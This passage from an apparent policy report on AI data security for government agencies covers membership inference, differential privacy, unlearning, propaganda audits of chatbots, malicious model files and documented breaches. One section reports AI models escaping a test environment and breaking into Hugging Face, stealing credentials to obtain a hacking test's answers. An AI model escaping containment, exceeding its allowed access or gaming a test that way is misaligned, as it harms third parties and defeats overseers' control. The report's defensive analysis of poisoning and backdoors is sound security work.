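Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not. Some text is easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on it, so a strong attack trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles when predicting that record.

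Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to infer whether particular texts were in a model's training data. Under normal training conditions, the attack's AUC, which measures how well it distinguishes training data from other data, stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers used half as much training data and went through it twice.

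The effect of repetition is clearer in Wei and colleagues' largest model. The best of four simpler attacks scored 0.571 on biographies that appeared once, 0.897 at 16 copies and a perfect 1.0 at 64. Several of Noor and colleagues' fine-tuned models were also highly exposed, with scores above 0.96. This attack is therefore a greater risk to the people in the benefits agency's fine-tuning set than to someone whose name appears once on the web.

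An agency has to test for extraction and membership inference separately. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of the two attacks on individual records. In Noor and colleagues' tests, the score that recognised training records so well was close to chance (0.544) at predicting which of them an attacker could extract.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, limits what an attacker can learn about one record, whatever attack he or she uses. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record. M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

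P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon), or privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an attacker starts with 1-to-1 odds that the agency trained on a certain claimant's record. Anything the attacker observes from the model is at most e¹ ≈ 2.72 times as likely with the record as without it, so the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, or a confidence of 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 73 percent. An attacker who started at 1 percent confidence could reach only about 2.7 percent.

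The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is to limit how far each example can move the weights and add random noise to every update. Noor and colleagues did this with ε = 5 and recovered none of the addresses and phone numbers, even those with 50 copies in the training data. Limiting the updates without adding noise was unreliable. On Gemma-3-1B, the extraction rate for items with 50 copies rose from 61.7 to 83.3 percent.

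The formal guarantee at ε = 5 is much weaker than this result suggests. By the same arithmetic, it allows an attacker who starts with even odds to become 99.3 percent confident. The guarantee also normally covers one training example, not one person. If a claimant appears in ten examples, the effective budget is up to ten times larger, and even ε = 1 then guarantees almost nothing. To protect each claimant, the agency would have to treat everything about that person as a single record, which requires more noise. The experiment is good evidence that noise stops the attacks Noor and colleagues tried, but a foreign intelligence service might have better ones.

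Private training can severely reduce accuracy. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, it lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 86.5 to 73.8 percent, and LLaMA-3.2-1B's from 78.8 to 47.4 percent, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model trained with differential privacy throughout pre-training, with ε of at most 2. The researchers detected no memorisation, but the model answered only 11.2 percent of questions on a trivia test, against 39.8 percent for a comparable model trained without differential privacy. They judged its usefulness similar to that of models from about five years earlier.

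Differentially private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, including some about recent AI products, and had it write articles on those products. An automated checker found support for 37.7 percent of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9 percent, so training at ε = 8 produced no measurable improvement on these topics.

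The document assistant could partly avoid this drawback by taking its facts from retrieved manuals and using differentially private fine-tuning only for the style and structure of its answers. But differential privacy in training protects only what enters the weights, so it doesn't protect a claimant's file that the software retrieves.

### Masking, synthetic data and federated learning

The NSA guidance also recommends masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones. Masking works for a phone number, but the rest of a file may still identify its owner. Wei and colleagues inserted chats under randomly assigned usernames into a model's training data, then gave the model a description of a person and ten usernames to choose from. At best, it picked the right username 34 percent of the time, for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Rewording doesn't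 solve the problem either, because models trained on paraphrased biographies still revealed the personal details in them.

Synthetic data made to resemble real records can reproduce details that the generating model memorised. NCSC-NZ's edition of the guidance says neither anonymisation nor synthetic data prevents extraction, though both can limit the damage.

In federated learning, several offices train a model on their own records and send only changes to the model to a central server. Because the records stay in separate offices, a breach of any one store does less harm. However, Noor and colleagues' attacks required only query access to the finished model, so keeping the records separate would not by itself stop them. The offices would still need differential privacy or careful selection of the training data.

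### Classifying outputs and combined data

The NSA and its partners would rather give outputs the same classification as inputs than build separate guardrails. The experiments support this preference, since the safeguards of four large companies failed to stop Ahmed and colleagues. For the same reason, the intelligence agency should treat a recogniser fine-tuned on secret pictures as secret, even when it examines a public photograph. However, if the benefits agency fine-tuned its assistant on confidential files, it would have to treat even an answer about office opening hours as confidential. Separate models for public and confidential work would be more practical.

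The rule is less useful when harmless items become sensitive when combined. One commercial picture of a port reveals little, but a model that counts the vehicles in 300 such pictures might reveal preparations for an invasion. Each input is public, so the rule would make the result public too. A benefits file without a name may still identify someone through a village, a rare illness and a date of birth. NCSC-NZ's edition advises organisations to consider what others could derive from their data and warns about aggregation, but does not explain how to classify the result. An output should be classified at least as highly as its inputs, and a person should review any output that combines many records.

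In Wei and colleagues' tests, attackers who already knew more about a person recovered more of that person's remaining information, so details from an earlier breach could make a model easier to exploit.

### Deleting what a model has learned

The only sure way to remove a record's influence is to retrain from a point before the model was trained on it. If the record was in the agency's fine-tuning data, the agency can return to the vendor's original model and repeat the fine-tuning without it. An agency that has split its data among many separately trained models, as in the voting scheme for resisting poisoned data, has to retrain only the model that used the record. But if the record was in the vendor's pre-training data, retraining would probably cost too much to do for one claimant.

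Unlearning methods are meant to remove chosen records from a model by adjusting its weights, while keeping everything else. Wei and colleagues tested three on their largest model. All three weakened the model's memory of the targeted records, but they also damaged its knowledge of similar records that it should have kept. A benefits agency that used one to erase a claimant's record might make its assistant less accurate about other people.

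A model may still contain a record that it has stopped revealing. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of names and email addresses, then on unrelated text until the models revealed fewer of the pairs. They then had each model generate more such pairs and fine-tuned it on those it rated most likely. In one comparison, this raised the share of addresses they could recover from 42 to 63 percent. The same fine-tuning produced no gain in a matching model that had not been trained on the addresses, so ordinary guesswork does not explain the result.

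This weakens the case for Wei and colleagues' suggestion of placing sensitive data early in training, where later text can overwrite it. Li and colleagues' attack worked much less well after deliberate unlearning, and on random pairings that offered no pattern to exploit. A claim number may therefore be safer than an email address built from a person's name. The attack required access to the model's weights or another way to fine-tune it, but the agency fine-tunes its models regularly. It should repeat its extraction tests after every update, including for records that an earlier version no longer revealed.

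## What has been observed on the open web and in public model libraries

In the experiments described so far, researchers made the poison themselves. To find out whether anyone else is making it, investigators have searched chatbot answers, web archives, and the libraries from which engineers download models and datasets. The case they have studied most is the Pravda network, the pro-Russian websites that Hershkovitz uses as an example.

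### The Pravda network

The network consists of around 180 domains and subdomains in many languages, according to Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian affairs. The sites publish almost nothing original and mostly copy and translate material from pro-government Russian blogs and media. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated their output at roughly three million articles a year, as Ridl reports. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put it at 3.6 million for 2024, a figure repeated in Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*. The sites have very few readers. The Decoder found that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

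The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's main purpose was probably to influence AI models rather than human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Researchers call this "LLM (large language model) grooming". The inference is reasonable, but page counts can't confirm it, because a contractor paid by the article would produce much the same websites. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns also often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Internal documents or testimony could establish the motive.

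### Why the audits disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots. It asked them about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 percent of responses, gave no real answer in 18.22 percent and debunked the story in the rest, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

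A few weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8 percent, but only four of those answers used the link to support a false claim.

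The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim while flagging it as disinformation. But the obscure subjects cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies' rates. Five of the 13 questions in the second study came from NewsGuard's report, and they produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers were among those 160, the rate for these questions would be 13 percent, well under half of NewsGuard's. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the counting rule or the choice of chatbots. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because NewsGuard did not release its full set of questions or its results for each chatbot.

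Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their three questions on well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never produced one. The links appeared only with narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

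This test is weak because a propagandist who deliberately filled data voids would produce the same pattern, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They reply that the network copies everything, popular or obscure, and so does not seem to target voids. But a network that publishes three million articles a year will fill many voids without targeting them. The data-void theory also fits the links better than it fits the false answers, because Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to a Pravda site.

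The results of later audits varied just as much. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52 percent refuted them outright, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported the highest rates, using topics deliberately chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and mainstream media ignore them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent.

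*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), the latest and largest audit, reached a much more reassuring result. Its system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, even when the question came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for questions drawn from ordinary news.

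| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda sites | Ten chatbots, total not given here | False story repeated | 34 percent |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, mostly obscure | 416 | Claim confirmed | 5 percent |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | Claim supported or amplified | About 17 percent |
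| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Claim repeated, even with a warning | 70–71 percent |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Answer agrees with the narrative | Under 10 percent |

The 70 percent figure includes answers that repeated the claim but also flagged or contradicted it. These made up 60 percent of the answers in which Claude repeated the claim, and 20 percent of Mistral's. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true lowers the rates to about 20 percent for Claude (0.70 × 0.28) and 34 percent for Mistral (0.71 × 0.48). The sample may also be narrow. The auditors asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and Mistral's answers ranged from yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If they repeated every question that often,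 the 128 answers per model cover only 16 claims.

ISD, a London think tank, found that the subject and wording of a question also affect how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. Chatbots cited these sources twice as often when asked about peace talks as when asked about refugees, and slanted questions affected ChatGPT most.

Greene and Shapiro provide the best estimate of how often a typical user would encounter this propaganda, but an average over 6,000 questions can be low even if almost every answer on a few topics is wrong. A caseworker asking about housing supplements is unlikely to raise one of those topics. An intelligence analyst is more likely to, because the job includes asking who controls an obscure village.

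### Live search and training data

The Volnoye claim dates from July 2026 and reached the models through live search, not training. An agency can block a website from its search tool, but this may help less than expected. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34), though the test was too small to measure a difference reliably. Other pages may have carried the same claims. The auditors also noticed that Claude sometimes searched without citing sources, so audits that only count links will miss some of the sources a model used.

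The most direct evidence on training data comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab took page addresses from the English-language Pravda site's directory and looked them up in the archive. They found 37 articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single crawl, they would make up only 0.002 percent of it. Graf and colleagues used a share fifty times larger to make models favour one company, and later training removed most of that effect. However, the articles could make up a far larger share of the pages on a topic that few other sites cover. DFRLab's prediction that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers is therefore plausible for obscure subjects but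 too strong as a general claim.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had absorbed the Pravda articles. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. Instead, the researchers gave the model the opening of older articles and checked whether it produced the rest:

- It completed a January 2023 article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had published the article, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
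- It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites. Their text loads only after a browser runs a script, which the archive's crawler does not do, so the archive had saved empty pages. Press releases on the same sites did not need the script, and the model could recite some of them.

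The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples cannot be used to estimate a rate. They do show that propaganda in an archive does not always reach a model, and that a web page's layout can determine whether it does. The RT article is also poor evidence of poisoning, because RT wrote it for human readers, or at least had plenty of reason to publish it without thinking of AI.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied absorption more systematically by comparing the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million of these Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with the articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political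 leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that removed every official Chinese outlet would have left most of the copied text in place.

Commercial models had evidently learned some of this material. When given the first ten words of a phrase typical of it, they produced the next ten between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. Models also described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and further training on scripted articles made a small open model's descriptions more favourable too.

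This is the strongest evidence that state-controlled text changes models' output. However, Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been unintentional, so it is not poisoning in the sense used here. A ministry that uses a commercial model to translate or summarise foreign news still has reason to worry about it.

### Malicious files in model libraries

Some files in public model libraries contain conventional malware. Many developers save models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights. Software that opens the file carries out those instructions, so an attacker can include one that runs a malicious program. The model may still work perfectly, so the engineer notices nothing. Attackers can also hide pieces of code among the weights, where ordinary antivirus software may not look, although something else has to extract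 and run that code.

Hugging Face, the largest public model library, lets outside companies scan its files. One of them, Protect AI, reported in April 2025 that it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models. That is equivalent to about 3.7 percent of the repositories, but "suspicious" includes a lot of harmless code. A year earlier, JFrog, another security company, had identified only about 100 models it considered truly malicious.

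Scanners flag safe models and miss malicious ones. In 2025 JFrog said that more than 96 percent of the models flagged by the library's existing scanners were false alarms, and that it had found 25 malicious models they had missed. JFrog has an interest in that result because it sells a rival product, but ReversingLabs also found two malicious models that year that had evaded the library's scanner because they were compressed in an unusual way. In its 2025 supply-chain guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends formats that hold only weights and cannot run code, and notes that these rarely have significant drawbacks. For the intelligence agency, refusing pickle files would be simpler and safer than relying on a scanner.

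These counts do not include backdoors that a model learned in training, because the scanners look for code. Running a backdoor detector on the whole library would produce too many false alarms for the count to be useful.

### Datasets with missing or wrong records

Public datasets often lack the records that an agency would need to investigate a suspected poisoning. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning, drawn from popular collections rather than a random sample. The sites hosting these datasets listed no licence for more than 70 percent of them, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. The group checked papers and original sources, which reduced the share without a known licence to about 30 percent, and found that the correct licence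 was often stricter than the one listed.

A follow-up study, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, yet more than 80 percent of the underlying content came with a ban on commercial use. These restrictions were lost as people copied and repackaged the material.

A wrong licence is not evidence of tampering, and neither study looked for poisoned data. But if dataset creators lose track of something as basic as the licence, they are unlikely to have kept a reliable record of who changed which item. If the benefits agency fine-tuned its assistant on such a dataset and something went wrong, it might be unable to find the source of the problem.

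### The evidence behind "already poisoning AI training data"

The Australian-led guidance says joint reporting has "confirmed" that adversaries are poisoning training data, but it does not name that reporting. The obvious candidate is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners published in May 2025. It calls poisoning web-scale datasets a viable threat, but its discussion of poisoning describes no actual attack. Its main evidence is research by Carlini and colleagues, who searched two datasets for earlier poisoning and found none.

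The guidance then cites unnamed 2025 research on how many organisations had been victims. The original October 2025 edition gave the figure as "around 25%". The March 2026 edition replaced this with "several organisations", a change missing from the published list of revisions.

The 25 percent probably came from a survey by ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26 percent of 3,001 security staff in Britain and the United States said their business had experienced AI data poisoning in the past year, while only 19 percent reported ransomware. That order is hard to believe, because ransomware victims receive a demand for money, whereas even specialists find poisoning difficult to detect. In the same survey, 71 percent said their organisation had been fined over data protection in the past year, which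 also seems far too high. The respondents may have counted any bad data as poisoning, or guessed. The agencies were right to drop the number, but they should have explained why.

"Confirmed" is too strong a word for the public evidence, though the agencies may have classified evidence that they cannot publish. Poison Fountain shows that people publish corrupted text for AI crawlers to collect, and the Pravda network may be doing something similar with propaganda. Neither is a documented case of a state planting a backdoor in a model.

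The audits also tested public chatbots, not government systems. A document assistant that searches only the agency's manuals and claimants' files would never retrieve a Pravda page, though its underlying model might have trained on one. Agencies whose assistants search the web could check their logs for known Pravda addresses. This would take little effort and would show whether the material had reached staff, but the agencies would still have to ask those staff whether it had changed a decision.

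## Recorded breaches and exposures at agencies and their suppliers

Court filings, letters to Congress and company statements describe particular failures at agencies and their suppliers, whereas audits of public chatbots reveal little about what happens inside governments. Five American incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough in these records to compare.

### Social Security data on an unapproved server

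The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to more than one in five Americans, which makes it a real counterpart to the hypothetical benefits agency. In early 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, joined the agency to look for fraud. Trade unions sued to keep them away from personal records, and on 20 March a federal judge temporarily barred their access.

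From 7 to 17 March 2025, members of the DOGE team shared data through links on a server run by Cloudflare, an outside company. The Social Security Administration (SSA) had not approved the server for this purpose. SSA found out only through a review of records it obtained in or after October 2025, and it could not determine what the team had shared or whether the data was still on the server. The Justice Department reported this in January 2026, when it corrected what the government had told the court. A lawyer for the unions forwarded the correction to the appeals court (Swift, 2026).

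SSA also could not open an encrypted file that a team member had emailed to another department on 3 March, with a copy to a senior DOGE adviser. The agency believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but the encryption kept it from confirming what its employee had sent.

This is the best-confirmed of the government cases because the government's own lawyers admitted it, even though doing so hurt their side. They did not say that any outsider had read the data.

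In February 2026 SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano (2026), told the Senate Finance Committee that experts had reviewed a year of emails and made forensic copies of hardware. He said they had found no evidence that data had reached a political advocacy group that one team member had signed an agreement with. His answers did not mention Cloudflare. He also pointed to staff departures and a reorganisation in June 2025, but these were not a response to the sharing, which the agency discovered months later. Senator Gary Peters asked why SSA could not establish what had gone to the server. In July 2026 Senators Whitehouse and Wyden (2026) complained that the agency had again failed to answer their questions about a forensic audit it had promised.

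### The disputed cloud copy

In August 2025, Charles Borges, then SSA's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had obtained a live copy of the Numident database in a cloud environment that they administered themselves. His lawyers set out the allegation in Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). Numident contains everything people submit when they apply for a Social Security card, including birth details, citizenship and parents' names, and covers more than 300 million people.

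According to the complaint, a career official had assessed the plan that June and called it high-risk. The environment had no formal security authorisation, and the people running it could open it to the public or install services not approved for government use. The official recommended against using real data. Managers gave the DOGE staff control of the environment but withheld the database until they understood how to monitor it. Borges alleges that Michael Russo, an official aligned with DOGE, then approved the transfer anyway.

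Bisignano (2025) replied that nobody had accessed, leaked, hacked or shared Numident data in any unauthorised way. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the data was in a long-standing environment walled off from the internet. Neither statement rules out the copy, since Borges did not claim that an outsider had broken in, and the DOGE staff had asked for a private area within the cloud that SSA already used. The two sides may be describing the same place and disagreeing about who was monitoring it.

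In its January correction, the Justice Department admitted that a DOGE team member had searched Numident on 24 March 2025, four days after the judge's order. This makes the commissioner's denial look weaker. The correction also supports one detail in Borges's complaint, the use of Cloudflare, but it does not confirm the cloud copy. It does not mention his disclosure either, as an article on Rep. Larson's website notes.

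A second, anonymous whistleblower has since alleged that a former DOGE engineer kept copies of Numident and another database, at least one of them on a thumb drive. The allegation remains unproved, and SSA flatly denied it, according to *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026). The agency's inspector general told Congress that his office was reviewing an anonymous complaint about misuse of the data, but declined to share more.

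Borges's complaint mentions AI in only one sentence, which cites reports that DOGE might want the data to train models. An earlier episode it describes is more relevant to data poisoning. Borges says that in March 2025 DOGE staff received access profiles that let them edit data in some databases and that identified the device in use rather than the person. If so, staff could have changed records without their names being recorded. The complaint offers no evidence that they did.

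### Contracting documents in ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks against hackers, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises Politico's original report, which cited four officials from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". DHS blocked ChatGPT for most staff, and Gottumukkala had asked for an exception.

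CISA confirmed that he had permission and described his use as short-term and limited, with DHS controls in place. It did not confirm what he uploaded. One of the officials said security sensors raised several alerts in the first week of August, but CISA said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July. DHS has not published the sensor logs, which would resolve this conflict.

DHS officials reviewed the uploads, but the outcome is unknown. In February, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked CISA for the findings, a list of the documents, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. Gottumukkala moved to another post at DHS later that month. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) mentions the uploads among several controversies, but the officials it quotes did not link the uploads to the move. In a June letter about a separate exposure of CISA information on GitHub, a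 code-sharing site, Grassley still called the ChatGPT case "allegations".

OpenAI may use what people enter in the public version to improve its models. Experiments on memorisation suggest that a model is unlikely to reproduce a contract that appeared only once in its training data, so the copy in the company's records is probably the greater risk. The same would apply if a caseworker pasted a claimant's letter into a public chatbot because the approved assistant was slow.

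### Mercor and the people who train models

Mercor, a San Francisco company valued at $10 billion, belongs to the labelling link of the supply chain because it hires contractors to produce training data and feedback for AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The intruders got in through LiteLLM, software that many firms use to connect their programs to AI models. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

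The size and contents of the theft are less certain because the details come from court filings and from the hackers, who have reasons to exaggerate. The Next Web (2026) put the theft at about four terabytes, including Mercor's source code, a user database, recorded video interviews and identity documents. The data may also include the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed on its website to have hundreds of gigabytes of the data, and Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer The Record's questions about the claim.

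Mercor hired outside forensic experts and said it had moved promptly to contain the incident. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April.

Mercor confirmed that data may have been exposed, but this does not rule out that someone also changed data. Whether data was changed matters more to a government agency that buys a model trained with Mercor's help. The agency would have trouble finding out, because its contract is with the model's vendor and Mercor has no obligation to it. It might not even know that Mercor had worked on the model.

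### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, the model library from which the intelligence agency might download its image model, announced an intrusion that had begun in the systems that process datasets. The company confirmed in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys its services use. It was still assessing whether customers' or partners' data was affected.

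Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the intruder was a group of its own AI models, which had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Some of the models' safeguards had been turned off for the test. Hugging Face replaced the credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to the police and other authorities. OpenAI restricted access to the unreleased model involved and brought in outside reviewers.

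In its announcement, Hugging Face said it had verified that its software packages were clean. For its public models and datasets, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering, which is a weaker claim. The difference matters because some stolen credentials let an intruder change files as well as read them, so a leak of those credentials can be the first step in a poisoning attack.

After the incident, former officials and security experts warned that something similar could happen to the US government through old systems, contractors or agencies' growing use of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). No federal system is known to have been breached in the incident, but their forecast is reasonable given how many old federal systems GAO's audit found running with known vulnerabilities.

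### Ordinary failures and special permissions

| Case | Link that failed | Immediate cause | How the public found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security links | Transfer between staff | Use of an unapproved server | Correction in a lawsuit | Ten months |
| Social Security cloud copy (disputed) | Storage | Developers allegedly ran their own environment | Whistleblower | Two months |
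| ChatGPT uploads (partly disputed) | Data given to an outside vendor | Use of an exception to a ban | Officials spoke to a reporter | About six months |
| Mercor | Labelling | Attack on a shared software component | Company statement | About a week after LiteLLM confirmed the attack |
| Hugging Face | Model and dataset library | Software flaws and stolen credentials | Company statement | Days |

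Most of these failures could have happened to an organisation that had never used AI. The Hugging Face case is the exception, since AI models carried out the attack and got in through the handling of datasets, though they exploited flaws in ordinary software. The cases support Sherman's argument that many risks to AI data are familiar and have known remedies.

Those remedies would not have been enough in the government cases, because the controls mostly existed already. DHS blocked ChatGPT, and its sensors reportedly detected the uploads. SSA had a list of approved services and, if Borges is right, an official who documented the cloud plan's flaws. People with authority, or with backing from those who had it, bypassed the rules or obtained exceptions. More encryption would do little to prevent this. SSA now forces encryption on USB drives, for example, which protects a lost drive but may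 not stop a departing employee who knows the password. An agency could do more by requiring that someone outside the requester's chain of command approve each exception, and that each exception expire on a fixed date.

The two companies disclosed their incidents much faster than the agencies did. Five cases are too few to show that this is typical, and a company that never disclosed its breach would not be in the table.

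### Leaks without poisonings

None of the five cases shows that poisoned data harmed a government AI system. Hershkovitz's memorandum and the Australian-led guidance don't name such a case either.

The nearest thing to data poisoning in these records is a deliberate falsehood by the government itself. Borges's lawyers cite an April 2025 New York Times report that SSA had listed thousands of migrants as dead to push them to leave the country. False death records would mislead any software that relied on them, including a document assistant, though the complaint does not connect them with an AI system. The people who changed the records were in charge of them, so a check for unauthorised changes would not have raised an alarm.

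The lack of public poisoning cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because it is much harder to notice than a leak. Data leaving a network can set off a sensor, as reportedly happened at CISA. Thieves advertise what they have stolen, and the people affected sue. A successful poisoner stays quiet, and the victim sees at most a wrong answer that looks like a labelling mistake or a clerk's error. To confirm a poisoning, investigators would have to find the altered item, show that the change was deliberate, and trace the system's behaviour back to it. SSA was unable to do something simpler, which was to establish which files its own staff had put on a server seven months earlier.

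The lack of publicly known poisonings is only weak evidence that none occurred, though it is no evidence that any did. Suppose that adversaries poisoned ten government systems last year, and that each case had a 2 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none would become public is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, compared with 100 percent if there had been no poisonings. The 2 percent is invented, but for any figure that low, an empty record is nearly as likely after ten poisonings as after none.

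Secrecy also distorts the record. An intelligence agency that found a backdoor in its image recogniser would have good reason not to announce it, because the attacker would learn which system had failed and how the agency knew. Civilian agencies withhold a lot too. SSA's inspector general will not confirm or deny that investigations exist, and the findings of the DHS review remain unpublished. By contrast, much of what the public knows about the Social Security cases comes from whistleblowers' lawyers and opposition politicians, who tend to present the worst plausible version of events.

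Finally, breach reports leave out risks that are not classed as breaches. If a contract allows a supplier's foreign engineers to maintain a defence cloud system, their access is authorised, so it will not appear in any count of incidents.

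## Dependence on suppliers: contract, procurement and court records

A supplier can harm an agency without altering or losing any of its data. The supplier may go out of business or refuse a task, or the government may ban it and leave staff without a tool they use every day. The evidence comes from procurement notices, contracts and lawsuits, which reliably record what the parties agreed to and fought over but are poor evidence of how well the systems worked.

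### One company to label the pictures

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, does on a large scale what the hypothetical intelligence agency does with its image recogniser. NGA (2024) describes Sequoia, a contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, as its largest data-labelling effort so far. The labels will help train the computer-vision models that NGA's Maven programme uses to detect, classify and track objects.

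In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) chose Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up that opened in 2020, for a data labeling contract worth up to $708 million. According to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, NGA can order work for three years and then has one option to extend the contract by four more. The company may earn much less than the maximum.

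NGA put the full request for proposals on a classified website. The public notice does not specify what clearances the annotators need, where they must work, how the company must store the pictures, or who keeps the labelling instructions when the contract ends, so outsiders cannot judge how well the contract protects NGA against bribery of annotators or theft of pictures. Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling for classified systems, so its annotators are probably vetted, but the public documents do not describe how.

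Hiring one specialist gives NGA fewer organisations to vet and fewer copies of secret images to track, and a single set of instructions should make the labels more consistent. Ten small contractors, each with its own network, would give a foreign intelligence service more networks to attack.

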